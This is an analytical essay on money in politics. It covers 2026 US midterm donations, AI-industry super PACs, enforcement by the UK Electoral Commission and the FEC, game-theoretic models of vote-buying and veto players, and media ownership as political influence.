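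These studies also cover a period when companies spent much less than they do now. Orlando Advocate's *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms*, which reports an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen, puts company spending on federal elections at $85 million in 2012 and $737 million in 2026. The 2026 cycle accounts for about 40% of all company spending on federal elections since *Citizens United*. Nobody yet knows whether spending on that scale changes policies that smaller sums did not.

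### The largest donor and the 2026 midterms

Elon Musk, the largest individual donor of 2024, gave about $290 million, most of it through America PAC, a super PAC he had founded to help elect Donald Trump. That is about twice what all British parties and candidates combined spent on their general election that year. In the 2026 midterms he gave $446 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026), though other counts are closer to $500 million. Musk alone gave about 60% as much as all companies combined, by Public Citizen's count. His gifts depend on *Buckley* and *SpeechNow*, so overturning *Citizens United* would leave much of the largest money in place.

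Independent groups had spent $3.1 billion on House and Senate races by 24 October. McCreary (2026), in *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle*, found that six of 794 groups had done more than a third of the outside spending by 5 October. This concentration isn't new, as the top six groups did 45% of the spending in 2022. Donations are also concentrated. The 40 largest donors had given $2.4 billion by mid-October, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million* (2026).

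The cap on gifts to candidates does little to restrain a donor as large as Musk, as the Senate race in Texas shows. He could give the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, only $3,500 per election. But in September he gave $158 million, about 45,000 times that limit, to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, which passed the same amount to a group supporting Paxton, according to Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026).

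| Texas Senate race | Paxton (Republican) | James Talarico (Democrat) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by the candidate | $22.3 million | $146.3 million |
| Spent by outside groups on his side | $298.5 million | $79.9 million |
| Total | $320.8 million | $226.2 million |

Talarico raised more than six times as much as Paxton, yet Paxton's side had about 40% more money overall. The totals overstate what that money could buy, because outside groups pay more for airtime than candidates do.

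Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Republicans were doing badly across the country, and donors tend to spend most where their side is in trouble, so the party might have lost by more without his money. Still, the losses suggest that even the country's largest donor can't reliably win a state for his side when voters are moving the other way.

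### The AI industry's super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over how strictly Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, gave half of the $80 million its super PAC had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

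The results below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which NDTV Profit published while two races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |
| Spending per winner | $1.3 million | $6.3 million |

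Leading the Future seems to have won seats at about a fifth of the price. But many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. A better measure compares the number of winners with the number one would have expected anyway. If candidate *i* had a chance *p*ᵢ of winning without the money, then

seats gained = winners − sum of *p*ᵢ over all candidates backed

Suppose 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 50% chance. The network should have expected 42 winners without spending anything, so 41 winners would mean it had gained no seats. These odds are hypothetical, but the real pattern looks similar. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing a WIRED article, reports that Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races. One of its losing candidates was Senator Darline Graham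 of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

The network put $27.4 million into primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. That fits the earlier evidence that advertising works best when voters know little about the candidates. The network's best-known victory was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million to help Bores, but he lost, so factors other than the amount of AI money on each side clearly mattered.

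Defeating Bores may have mattered beyond one seat if it frightened other legislators away from regulating AI. But NDTV Profit reports that the race also mobilized supporters of AI regulation, and that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, so legislators who feared the industry's money had reason to fear their voters more.

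Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee a donor the policy he wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. This partly supports the Court's view that independent spending is a poor way to buy a promise. But a donor who mainly wants to stop new laws may not need many promises, since he only has to keep enough legislators from agreeing on one.

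### Maine and Montana

Maine is one of two states that have looked for ways around the rulings. In November 2024, about three-quarters of its voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on gifts to committees that spend independently. The limit's supporters accept that independent spending is protected, but argue that a gift to a super PAC can still be part of a corrupt deal. A senator could promise her vote to a donor who gives $1 million to the super PAC supporting her, even if she never discusses its advertisements. A federal judge blocked the limit in July 2025 for much the same reasons as in *SpeechNow*, and its supporters appealed, hoping to bring the question to the Supreme Court. If they won, a billionaire could still spend unlimited amounts on his own advertisements, but could give a super PAC no more than $5,000 a year.

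In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on company spending in elections. Campaigners there have since proposed that the state, which gives companies their legal powers, stop granting them the power to spend on elections. The same rule would apply to companies from elsewhere that operate in Montana. The campaigners say this takes away no right, because a company can't have a right to use a power it was never given. Federal courts may well treat the proposal as equivalent to the old ban.

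Montana's supreme court kept the first version off the ballot in January 2026 because it combined changes that voters were entitled to consider separately. The campaigners then redrafted it as an ordinary law, which needs fewer signatures than a constitutional amendment. Even if courts upheld such a law, it would cover only companies and similar bodies, so rich individuals could keep spending as before.

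## Whether the rules are enforced

A limit that survives in court raises the price of power only if breaking it is likely to cost more than it gains. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover a breach and punish it, *F* the penalty, and *G* the gain from the breach. A party that cares only about the money will obey the rule if

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

If the expected penalty for breaking a rule is smaller than the party's gain from breaking it, the party does better by breaking the rule, which then works like a small tax. For example, a 10% chance of a £20,000 fine adds £2,000 to the expected cost of an illegal gift, however large the gift is.

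Britain's Electoral Commission can fine a party up to £20,000 per offence. In a policy paper, *Representation of the People Bill 2026* (2026), the UK government accepts that larger parties may see this as a "cost of doing business". It plans to raise the maximum to £500,000 through secondary legislation.

Suppose a party is considering an illegal gift of £9 million, the size of the legal gift Reform UK received in August 2025. The table compares the two maximum fines for a single offence.

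| | £20,000 maximum | £500,000 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Fine as a share of the £9 million | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Expected fine if the chance of punishment is 10% | £2,000 | £50,000 |
| Chance of punishment needed to deter a £100,000 gift | Impossible | 20% |
| Chance of punishment needed to deter the £9 million gift | Impossible | Impossible |

The higher maximum fine could deter fairly small breaches, but neither fine alone could deter a party from accepting the £9 million gift. A court can also make a party forfeit a gift it had no right to accept, so this penalty grows with the gift. With forfeiture and a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty for the £9 million gift is about £900,000 under the old maximum fine and £950,000 under the new one. Raising the fine increases the expected penalty by only about 5%, while doubling the chance of punishment would double it. Better detection therefore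 matters much more than higher fines for very large gifts.

The inequality describes a party willing to cheat. Most party treasurers probably obey the law without doing this calculation, and a scandal just before an election could hurt a party more than any fine.

### Who enforces the rules

The chance of punishment depends on who runs the enforcement body and what it can do.

| | UK Electoral Commission | Elections Canada and the Commissioner of Canada Elections | US Federal Election Commission (FEC) |
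|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | The King, at the request of the House of Commons | The House of Commons appoints the Chief Electoral Officer, who appoints the Commissioner | The president nominates up to six members, at most three from one party, and the Senate confirms them |
| What it can demand | Records from parties and campaigners; evidence from others once it opens an investigation | The Commissioner can ask a judge to order testimony or documents | Testimony and documents, if four members agree |
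| Can it prosecute? | No | The Commissioner can lay charges, which federal prosecutors take to court | No, but it can sue for civil penalties |
| Examples of heavy penalties | £70,000 (Conservative Party, 2017) | C$52,000 (Conservative Party, 2011); a month in jail (a former MP, 2015) | $3.8 million (the mortgage company Freddie Mac, 2006) |

The Electoral Commission has particular trouble gathering evidence. As Spotlight on Corruption's *Credible Deterrence* (2026) explains, the Commission can demand information from a bank or a social media company only after opening a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. It may need the bank's records to establish those grounds. The Commission also can't use its powers on anyone abroad, and must prove even its civil cases to the criminal standard. By contrast, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British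 data protection law, can demand documents without opening an investigation and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Representation of the People Bill would give the Electoral Commission responsibility for offences by candidates and local campaigners. Only the police and courts can pursue these offences now, and prosecution often seems too severe. The bill would also let the Commission share information with other regulators, though Spotlight on Corruption points out that many of them would have no legal power to share information in return. An amendment in the House of Lords would let the Commission demand any information it needs before an investigation, instead of only information about income and spending, according to *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?* (Jeffrey, 2026).

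Until 2022 the Commission could also prosecute, although it never did. The Conservative government removed this power when the Commission began preparing to use it. The government also gained the power to set out a strategy for the Commission. The bill would abolish that power, but some peers want to keep it, according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*. An enforcer will probably be more cautious if the politicians it investigates can reduce its powers.

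Canada's Commissioner is further from party politics, because an official, not a minister, appoints him. Canadian courts have also imposed prison time for breaking political finance laws, which British courts have never done. Prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine for wealthy candidates, who can treat a fine as an expense. Dean Del Mastro, a former Conservative MP, received a one-month jail sentence in 2015 for exceeding his spending limit at the 2008 election and concealing it.

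### The FEC without a quorum

The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation or approve a penalty. Since neither party can hold more than three of the six seats, neither can use the commission against its rivals without at least one vote from the other side. But three members of the same party can block action against it by voting together.

In late 2026 the FEC can't hold such a vote because only two members remain, both Democrats. President Trump removed its Democratic chair in early 2025, which she said was illegal, and three Republican members resigned during that year. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that the commission has not resolved a case or approved a new penalty since May 2025. In the previous 12 months it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, or about $5,600 per case.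 The backlog doubled within a year to 307 cases.

Both liberal and conservative groups have complaints pending. The Campaign Legal Center, for example, alleges that Trump illegally controls MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports him. The super PAC denies wrongdoing. A former FEC lawyer who now runs the center says the lack of enforcement has encouraged campaigns to test the limits of the law.

Spenders still face some legal risk, because the FEC has five years to seek civil penalties in court and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations. But nearly a third of the pending cases are approaching that deadline, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). On 1 December a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the FEC on a party-line vote, and the full Senate will probably confirm them before Democrats take control early next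 year.

Their arrival would restore the quorum, but with only four members, every decision would have to be unanimous. Suppose each member had an 80% chance of supporting action in a strong case and they decided independently. A full commission would reach the required four votes 90% of the time, and a four-member commission only 41% of the time. In practice members often vote with their party, which could make agreement even rarer in cases against politicians.

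The commission's workload has also outgrown its staff. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reports that the commission had 356 employees in 2010 and has 255 now, while the money federal campaigns raise has grown from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion. The amount raised per commission employee has risen from $14 million to $94 million.

### Signs of weak enforcement

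A small number of cases is the easiest sign of weak enforcement to find but the hardest to interpret. The Electoral Commission concluded 132 investigations in 2019/20 and 14 in 2024/25, and the total value of its fines fell from £90,580 to £7,450. Its annual spending on regulation rose from £8.3 million to £13.2 million, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the fall. Spotlight on Corruption suggests other reasons: there were fewer elections and no more national referendums, the Commission had decided to focus on helping parties comply, and it faced political attacks over earlier investigations. If the Commission's advice prevented breaches, the fall is partly good news.

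Since 2023, the London Metropolitan Police unit that handles election offences has received 50 to 60 allegations about political funding, around 50 of them from the Commission. The head of the National Crime Agency has suggested that the police have two open cases. Spotlight on Corruption found 28 police cases about donations since 2006 in public sources, of which 12 led to charges and six to convictions. The highest fine a court has imposed is £6,000. At that conviction rate, even someone whose case reached the police would face an expected fine of less than £1,300, assuming every conviction brought the highest fine.

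Low sentences also reduce the number of investigations. Most of the offences carry a maximum of one year in prison, and the head of the National Crime Agency told Parliament that an investigation would take considerably longer than that. A police force with limited staff can easily find more worthwhile cases for them to work on.

Another sign is that parties can treat fines as a cost. The Conservatives' £70,000 fine was 0.45% of what they had spent in the regulated period. But a small fine can still be adequate. Jeffrey contrasts Reform UK's recent fine of £2,187.50 with the £72 million it had just received. According to the Electoral Commission (2026), the party was fined for four failures to say on campaign material who was responsible for it, and the total included about £440 for paying late. Those offences were unrelated to the £72 million. A fairer test compares each fine with what the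 party gained from the offence.

Delay weakens even a large penalty, because the winner keeps whatever power the illegal money bought unless a court can cancel the result. Canada's Conservatives had won two more elections by the time they paid their C$52,000 fine in 2011 for overspending at the 2006 election. Del Mastro had also won re-election before his conviction.

A final sign is that volunteers can't follow the law. The British government has proposed almost 300 amendments to its own bill, and Picton and Hawley report that one of them, on declarations by overseas donors, is five pages long. The Electoral Commission worries that it will have too little time to train parties and their volunteers. Complicated rules catch more people who make honest mistakes, but they can also protect dishonest people, who can claim they misunderstood. A senior police officer told Parliament in 2021 that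 the complexity of the law made dishonesty hard to prove.

### Who really owns the money

Most rules about donors apply to the name on the declaration. If that name belongs to a company whose real owner is unknown, an investigator can't tell whether he is a foreigner or has already given the maximum through someone else. If she has a 10% chance of identifying him and then a 50% chance of getting him punished, the overall chance of punishment is 5%. Adding a second rule against the same gift wouldn't help much, because it would give her another charge to bring but she would still have to identify him. If better ownership records raised her chance of identifying him to 40%, the overall chance would rise to 20% for every rule he had broken.

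Companies, associations and nonprofit groups hide owners and donors in different ways. A company appears on a public register, but its shares may belong to another company in a country where British investigators have no powers. Britain has no such register of owners for unincorporated associations, which have to report only political gifts above certain thresholds. The bill would lower those thresholds. In the United States, some nonprofit groups can campaign or give to super PACs without publicly naming their donors. A super PAC can then report its income accurately, but voters learn only the nonprofit's name. CBS News found that groups with undisclosed donors had handled hundreds of millions of dollars during the 2026 campaign.

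Individuals can also pass on other people's money. In 2009 Parliament approved a rule that would make large donors declare whether anyone had paid them in connection with the gift, with criminal penalties for lying. No government has brought it into force. The current government intends to, but Spotlight on Corruption reports that lawyers consider the wording too vague and too dependent on the donor's own judgment.

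Disclosure can also work when the regulator isn't functioning. The FEC has kept publishing campaigns' financial reports throughout its shutdown, so journalists could tell voters before the midterms who the largest declared donors were, whereas any fine on those donors would have come too late.

The main objection to disclosing donors' names is that it exposes them to harassment, especially if they support an unpopular cause. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court let the NAACP keep its members' names from a hostile state government for this reason. The argument is strong for small donors and members of vulnerable groups, but much weaker for people who give millions of dollars, because voters have more reason to know about them and they can usually afford to protect themselves.

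### Does reform reduce corruption?

Political finance reform may reduce corruption even in countries with weak institutions, where rules often go unenforced. In the broadest study, *Do Political Finance Reforms Reduce Corruption?*, Hummel, Gerring and Burt (2019) compared public subsidies for politics with measures of corruption in 175 countries from 1900 to 2015, and interviewed members of the elite in Paraguay about its reforms. They conclude that reform reduces corruption even where countries implement it unevenly. In an earlier version, *Do Political Finance Laws Reduce Corruption?* (2018), they found the clearest effect on embezzlement.

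They argue that subsidies make politicians less dependent on private money, and that reform brings more punishment from courts and the press. But their data measure subsidies, so the results are much weaker evidence about limits on donations or spending. Subsidies may also be easier to enforce. A state can refuse to pay a party that doesn't submit its accounts, without first discovering a hidden gift or winning a court case.

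The evidence that subsidies to political parties reduce corruption is also disputed. Countries often introduce subsidies while becoming richer and more democratic, and those changes may reduce corruption on their own. In *Public Funding of Political Parties Is Unlikely To Reduce Corruption*, Lipcean and McMenamin accept that the case for subsidies is intuitive but doubt that they work.

Evidence from American states is no more encouraging for reformers. In *Do State Campaign Finance Reforms Reduce Public Corruption?*, Cordis and Milyo examined 25 years of corruption cases and convictions and found no convincing evidence that state reforms had reduced them. Convictions are a poor measure of corruption, though, because they also depend on enforcement. If a reform cut the number of corrupt deals from 100 to 50 but raised the chance of conviction from 10% to 20%, the number of convictions would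 stay at ten. The Lithuanian study of company donations avoids this problem by counting the public contracts that donors won, which don't depend on prosecution.

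## How many people have to be won over to change a law

A donation limit that regulators enforce makes it harder to win a legislator's favor, but the price of a law also depends on how many such favors a buyer needs. To count them, an observer can list everyone who could stop a particular decision, such as a new tax on land. These are called veto players. The list includes people the constitution doesn't mention, such as a committee chair who can keep a bill from coming to a vote, but leaves out anyone who always follows another veto player. If one party controls both chambers of a legislature and its members always obey its leader, the two chambers count as one veto player.

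### Buying votes against a rival

The simplest estimate of what a law costs, the number of votes needed times the price of each, works only if nobody else is buying votes. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a contest between two buyers. The first wants a new law and makes offers to legislators. Her rival wants to keep the old law and can make his own offers after seeing hers. The payments could be bribes, campaign money or help with another bill.

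Suppose a buyer wants to change a law in a legislature of nine members who don't mind how they vote, and a rival has $1 million to spend on stopping her. If she pays only five members, the rival can get the other four for almost nothing and needs to win back just one of her five. To prevent that, she must pay each of them $1 million, or $5 million in total. If she pays all nine, he has to win back five, which would use up his budget at $200,000 each, so she can stop him by spending $1.8 million.

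In general, if the rival has *W*, a law needs *m* votes, and the buyer pays *k* members equally, then

cost = *k* × *W* / (*k* − *m* + 1)

The last column of the table changes one assumption. Four of the nine members now dislike the law, and each wants an extra $400,000 to vote for it.

| Members paid | Members the rival must win back | Basic payment to each | Total if nobody minds | Total if four dislike the law |
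|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 6 | 2 | $500,000 | $3.0 million | $3.4 million |
| 7 | 3 | $333,000 | $2.3 million | $3.1 million |
| 8 | 4 | $250,000 | $2.0 million | $3.2 million |
| 9 | 5 | $200,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |

Paying every member is cheapest when none of them dislikes the law, but if four dislike it, paying seven members is cheapest. Paying a bare majority of five would be cheapest only if each of those four wanted more than $2 million, twice the rival's budget.

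Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that Groseclose and Snyder had made a mistake about when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000). Their main result, that a larger majority can cost less than a bare one, still stands.

The cost of winning over enough people is a multiple of the opposing side's budget, so it is small when no one is spending against the change. A customs exemption that costs each taxpayer a few pennies may have no organized opponent, and legislators with no preference either way would then pass it for almost nothing. Extra veto players therefore raise the price of obscure favors much less than the price of laws with well-funded opponents.

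### Passing a law and blocking one

A second chamber with equal powers gives the rival another place to stop the law. If both chambers have nine members, the buyer has to spend $1.8 million in each, for a total of $3.6 million, because the rival will target whichever chamber is cheaper. A president with an absolute veto adds another $1 million.

Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012), in *Sequential legislative lobbying*, describe a general way to calculate this multiple, which they call the hurdle factor. The buyer must spread her payments so that winning over any group able to block the law would cost the rival his whole budget. A defender who has to make his offers first must likewise make every group able to pass the law too expensive for the buyer.

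The table gives both multiples, assuming that members don't care which way they vote. The figures for the United Nations Security Council come from Le Breton and colleagues, who don't claim that its members sell their votes. The row for the United States applies their method to simple majority votes and counts a tie in the Senate as a defeat.

| Who decides | Cost of passing, as a multiple of the opponent's budget | Cost of blocking by moving first, as a multiple of the opponent's budget |
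|---|---|---|
| One chamber of nine, simple majority | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| One chamber of nine, two-thirds majority | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Two chambers of nine | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Two chambers of nine and a president with an absolute veto | 4.6 | 1 |
| US Congress and president | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| UN Security Council | 6.4 | 1 |

The American president adds only about 0.3 to the cost of passing a law, because Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. A veto therefore stands only with the support of just over a third of one chamber, and the buyer has already paid those members. Most bills have long needed 60 votes in the Senate, which raises the cost of passing them from 4.3 to 4.8.

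Having more veto players makes it more expensive to change a law and cheaper to block a change. On the Security Council, a defender of the status quo who lobbies first has to win over only the five permanent members, because any of them can veto a resolution. Le Breton and colleagues calculate that blocking a resolution would cost two-thirds more if it needed the approval of only three of the five.

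A defender can often spend even less by waiting for the other side to move. If a buyer needs $3.6 million to change the law but has only $3 million, she does best to offer nothing, and her rival keeps the old law for free. Low spending on both sides may therefore mean that the defender is too strong to challenge.

### Who gains from obstruction

Rules that let a few people block a law mostly benefit those who already have what they want, such as a family that doesn't want a new inheritance tax or a company in an industry with few rules. A rich person who needs a new law, such as one allowing the sale of state property, has to win over more people. So does a party of poor voters that wants a new welfare program.

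Veto players also protect favors that someone has already bought. Suppose a tax break costs $1.8 million in a country with one legislative chamber, and the next government repeals it after four years. The buyer has paid $450,000 a year. If a second chamber doubles the price but makes the law last 12 years, the buyer pays $300,000 a year. An observer can work out the price of a law by counting veto players, but also needs to know how long such laws usually last to calculate the price per year.

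Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig (2023), in *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, compared public opinion with policy on welfare and immigration in different countries. Governments followed shifts in opinion where one chamber was dominant, but not where both chambers were strong. This supports the prediction that a second chamber makes change harder, but it also means that a second chamber that protects against wealthy buyers may make governments less responsive to voters.

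A second chamber makes a law harder to change only if its members examine the bills the first chamber sends them. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* (Brown and Garlick, 2023) found that second chambers in American states were less likely to agree to the first chamber's bills where legislators had more time and resources. Testa's *Bicameralism* warns that having two chambers can even help pressure groups when neither has time to consider a bill's consequences. A lobbyist who gets a clause added to a long budget bill the night before a deadline may not have to persuade either chamber of its merits.

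Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* argues that adding veto players doesn't necessarily reduce the number of laws, because a second chamber in an American legislature can also propose bills. A buyer whom the House ignores can start in the Senate, so she has two chances to get her proposal onto the agenda, though she still needs both chambers to agree.

### Congress and parliaments

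In 2000, three-quarters of the Republicans and a third of the Democrats in the US House of Representatives voted to make normal trade relations with China permanent. Both parties were split, so lobbyists could usefully approach members of either one. They would have had less reason to do so in a parliament where most members vote with their party.

*Lobbying and Legislative Organization* (Bennedsen and Feldmann 2002) uses this vote to introduce its explanation for the difference. In its model, three legislators decide how much to spend on projects in their districts and share the cost equally. Two of them form the government, and one of those two proposes a budget that needs one other vote. A lobby group wants to maximize total spending. It can look for evidence that a district values the projects highly, and it can hide what it finds but can't invent evidence.

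If *a* is the expected value of each unit of spending to the proposer's district and *b* the expected value to her partner's, she proposes total spending of

3 × *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose each district is equally likely to value a unit at 1 or at 2. Without evidence, the expected value in every district is 1.5, and total spending is 2.25. But if the lobby shows that the third legislator's district values a unit at 2, the proposer deals with him instead of her partner in government, and spending rises to 2.57. The lobby does best to search only in the third legislator's district. If it finds nothing there, the proposer still has her usual partner and spends as much as before.

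In a parliament, the proposer can make the budget a matter of confidence, so that the government falls if she loses the vote. If it falls, her partner has only a two-in-three chance of joining the next government. To avoid that risk, he will accept a worse deal for his district. Except near the end of the term, the proposer usually gains more from his loyalty than from bringing in the third legislator, so the lobby's evidence about the third district is useless.

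This threat doesn't work in the last round before an election, because the government is about to end anyway. Bennedsen and Feldmann therefore predict that lobbying of parliaments rises toward the end of the term, while lobbying of Congress stays high throughout. In their simulations, lobbyists usually have the same incentive in both systems only in the last round.

The model is about information, but it may also explain why a donor gets less from an individual member of a parliament. If being in government is worth $900,000 to a legislator, helping to bring the government down costs him an expected $300,000, which a donor would have to make up. In a companion article, *Lobbying Legislatures* (2002), Bennedsen and Feldmann find a similar difference between Congress and a parliament whose governing coalition is fixed. Their empirical evidence, which they call casual, is mainly that parliaments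 hold fewer public hearings and that fewer groups contact their members.

*Lobbying and Legislative Bargaining* (Helpman and Persson, 1998) analyzes payments instead of information. In its model, policy in a congressional system strongly favors whoever sets the agenda. In a parliamentary system, policy favors the governing coalition, but the member who sets the agenda has no particular advantage within it. A donor in Washington should therefore focus mainly on the people who decide which bills get a vote. In a country with a coalition government, winning over the minister who drafts a bill may not be enough, because the other coalition parties can demand changes.

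### When one leader decides

If the members of a party always vote together, a buyer has to win over its leader instead of each member. Suppose three such parties have three seats each in the nine-member legislature, so any two can pass a law. By the earlier formula, the buyer has to spend $1.5 million instead of $1.8 million. If one party has five seats, she needs only its leader and can outbid her rival with $1 million.

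Party discipline therefore raises the price of influence for someone who approaches members one at a time, but lowers it for someone who can reach the leadership. The price is lowest when a governing party depends on one donor for most of its income. In Britain, few others could block what such a donor wanted, because the prime minister normally controls a majority in the Commons and the House of Lords can delay most bills for only about a year. In the United States, the same donor would still need enough votes in both chambers of Congress.

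A leader also depends on the party's legislators. Conservative MPs forced Boris Johnson to resign as prime minister in 2022, and a leader who gave a donor something the party's MPs hated could be forced out too. To judge how much a leader can deliver, an observer can check how often governments lose votes or withdraw bills because of rebellions, and whether legislators can remove the leader.

Legislatures may also create their own hurdles in response to lobbying. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, assume that each chamber organizes itself to maximize its members' payments. They find that a presidential veto or a second chamber encourages a chamber to add internal hurdles, such as powerful committees. In the working-paper version, they add that a single-chamber legislature has an incentive to give power to one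 person, such as a prime minister. If so, abolishing a second chamber could lower the price of a law by more than the hurdle factor suggests, because the remaining chamber might also weaken its committees.

### How far to trust the models

Vote-buying models predict who has an advantage better than how much anyone will pay. They assume that a buyer can see how legislators vote and that everyone keeps their promises. They also depend heavily on who moves last. Le Breton and colleagues describe another model, by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, in which both sides can keep raising their offers. The winner is then the side with the larger total of

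budget + ½ × (value that legislators place on voting for that side)

In this version, legislators' convictions can make up for a buyer's smaller budget. A buyer with $2 million can beat a rival with $3 million if the legislators who agree with her place a combined value of $4 million on voting her way and no legislators agree with him.

Members' convictions protect a law less when they care about whether it passes rather than how they vote. Suppose all three members of a small legislature support a law, and a rival wants to pay them to defeat it. If he pays only two to vote against it, either could save the law by switching back, so each will want compensation for its defeat. If he pays all three, no single member can save it, so each may accept a small payment. Le Breton and colleagues find that the law's backer must therefore spend as much as the rival's whole budget, even if all members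 strongly support the law.

The risk to a legislator's reputation is harder to price, because she may lose the next election if she obviously votes for money. The risk grows with the number of members a buyer pays, since any of them could expose her. A real buyer may therefore prefer to approach fewer people than the model suggests. Much lobbying also helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyists do more for the cause, by giving them research and draft amendments, rather than trying to change anyone's mind.

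Another objection is that there seems to be too little money in politics for donors to be buying policy on a large scale. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that American campaign contributions are mostly a way of taking part in politics, which donors enjoy for its own sake. But contributions would also be small if influence were cheap. In Helpman and Persson's model, they are very small even though lobbying has a marked effect on policy. The total amount given is therefore consistent with both explanations. Better evidence would be whether donors give much more to a legislator when she becomes a committee chair and stop when she loses the post. People who simply enjoy supporting her would have less reason to change their giving in this way.

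### Regulators, civil servants and judges

Legislatures leave many details to regulators and ministers, so a company that can't get a law through two chambers may still get what it wants from one official. It only has to spend enough for the cheapest route that works. For example, a bank might find it impossible to get a limit on risky lending repealed, but fairly easy to persuade a regulator to define "risky" more narrowly.

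A professional civil service makes this route more expensive. If officials get their jobs on merit and ministers can't easily dismiss them, a donor who has persuaded a minister still has to deal with officials who owe neither of them anything. Those officials can refuse to break the law, warn that a contract is bad value, and leave a written record. If ministers can replace officials at will, persuading the minister may be enough.

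Independent judges can overturn a decision after a donor has paid for it. If the courts overturn half of these decisions, a donor has to pay for two, on average, to keep one.

A British planning dispute illustrates both. In January 2020 the housing secretary, Robert Jenrick, approved plans by the businessman Richard Desmond to build about 1,500 homes in London, against a planning inspector's recommendation. The approval came a day before a new local charge that would have cost Desmond about £40 million. Two weeks later, Desmond gave the Conservative Party £12,000. The local council went to court, where Jenrick conceded that his decision was unlawful because it appeared biased, though he denied actual bias. The court quashed the approval. Nobody has shown that the gift was payment for the approval, but anyone hoping to buy such a decision would have needed it to withstand both the inspector's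 written advice and a court challenge.

Independence also has drawbacks. Civil servants can obstruct a government that voters have just elected, and judges can protect the influence of the wealthy as well as limit it. The American judges who struck down spending limits were independent, and their rulings made it easier for the rich to buy political influence.

Electing judges makes it easier for voters to remove them but gives donors another way to influence them. In 2004 Don Blankenship, the head of the coal company Massey Energy, spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court while the company was preparing to appeal a $50 million verdict. The judge later joined the 3–2 majority that overturned it. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that the judge should not have taken part because the risk of bias was too great. The state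 court reheard the case without him and again ruled for the company, so Blankenship's money may not have changed the result. Appointed judges don't need campaign money, but wealthy people can still try to influence the politicians who appoint them.

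## Who owns the media that voters rely on

A businessman who can't win over enough legislators can try to change what their voters hear. Campaign law usually counts the money he spends on television advertisements but not the money he spends buying a television channel. British law excludes newspaper articles and licensed broadcasts from the spending that third parties must report, and Canadian law excludes news and editorials from election advertising. American law has a similar exemption unless a party, political committee or candidate controls the outlet.

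Without these exemptions, a regulator would have to put a price on every critical article, and a newspaper that covered an election thoroughly might reach its limit halfway through the campaign. But the exemptions let an owner help a party far more than any donation limit would allow.

The purchase price overstates what this help costs him, because he also gets a business that he can run and later sell. What he really pays for influence is the profit he gives up. If he pays *P* for an outlet, could earn a return *r* elsewhere, and earns *y* from the outlet, including any change in its value, then

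cost per year = *P* × (*r* − *y*)

Suppose a wealthy buyer pays £500 million for a channel that returns 4% a year, when a fund would have returned 7%. His influence costs him £15 million a year in lost returns. If the channel also returned 7%, his influence would cost him nothing.

The British channel GB News, where Reform UK's leader Nigel Farage has presented a show, lost £33.4 million in the year to May 2024, according to its accounts. That is almost as much as a British party can spend on a national campaign, and none of it counted as political spending. New channels often lose money for ordinary commercial reasons, so the loss doesn't prove that the investors were paying for influence.

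### Britain's ban on political advertising

British broadcasters must be impartial and can't sell political advertisements. Parliament introduced the advertising ban in 1954, when it first allowed commercial television. The ban applies all year and covers pressure groups as well as parties. The main parties get free airtime instead.

In 1998 the Neill Committee, which was reviewing party funding for the government, recommended keeping the ban on political advertising because it made campaigns cheaper and parties less dependent on rich donors. The ban reduces the demand for political money, unlike a donation limit, which reduces the supply.

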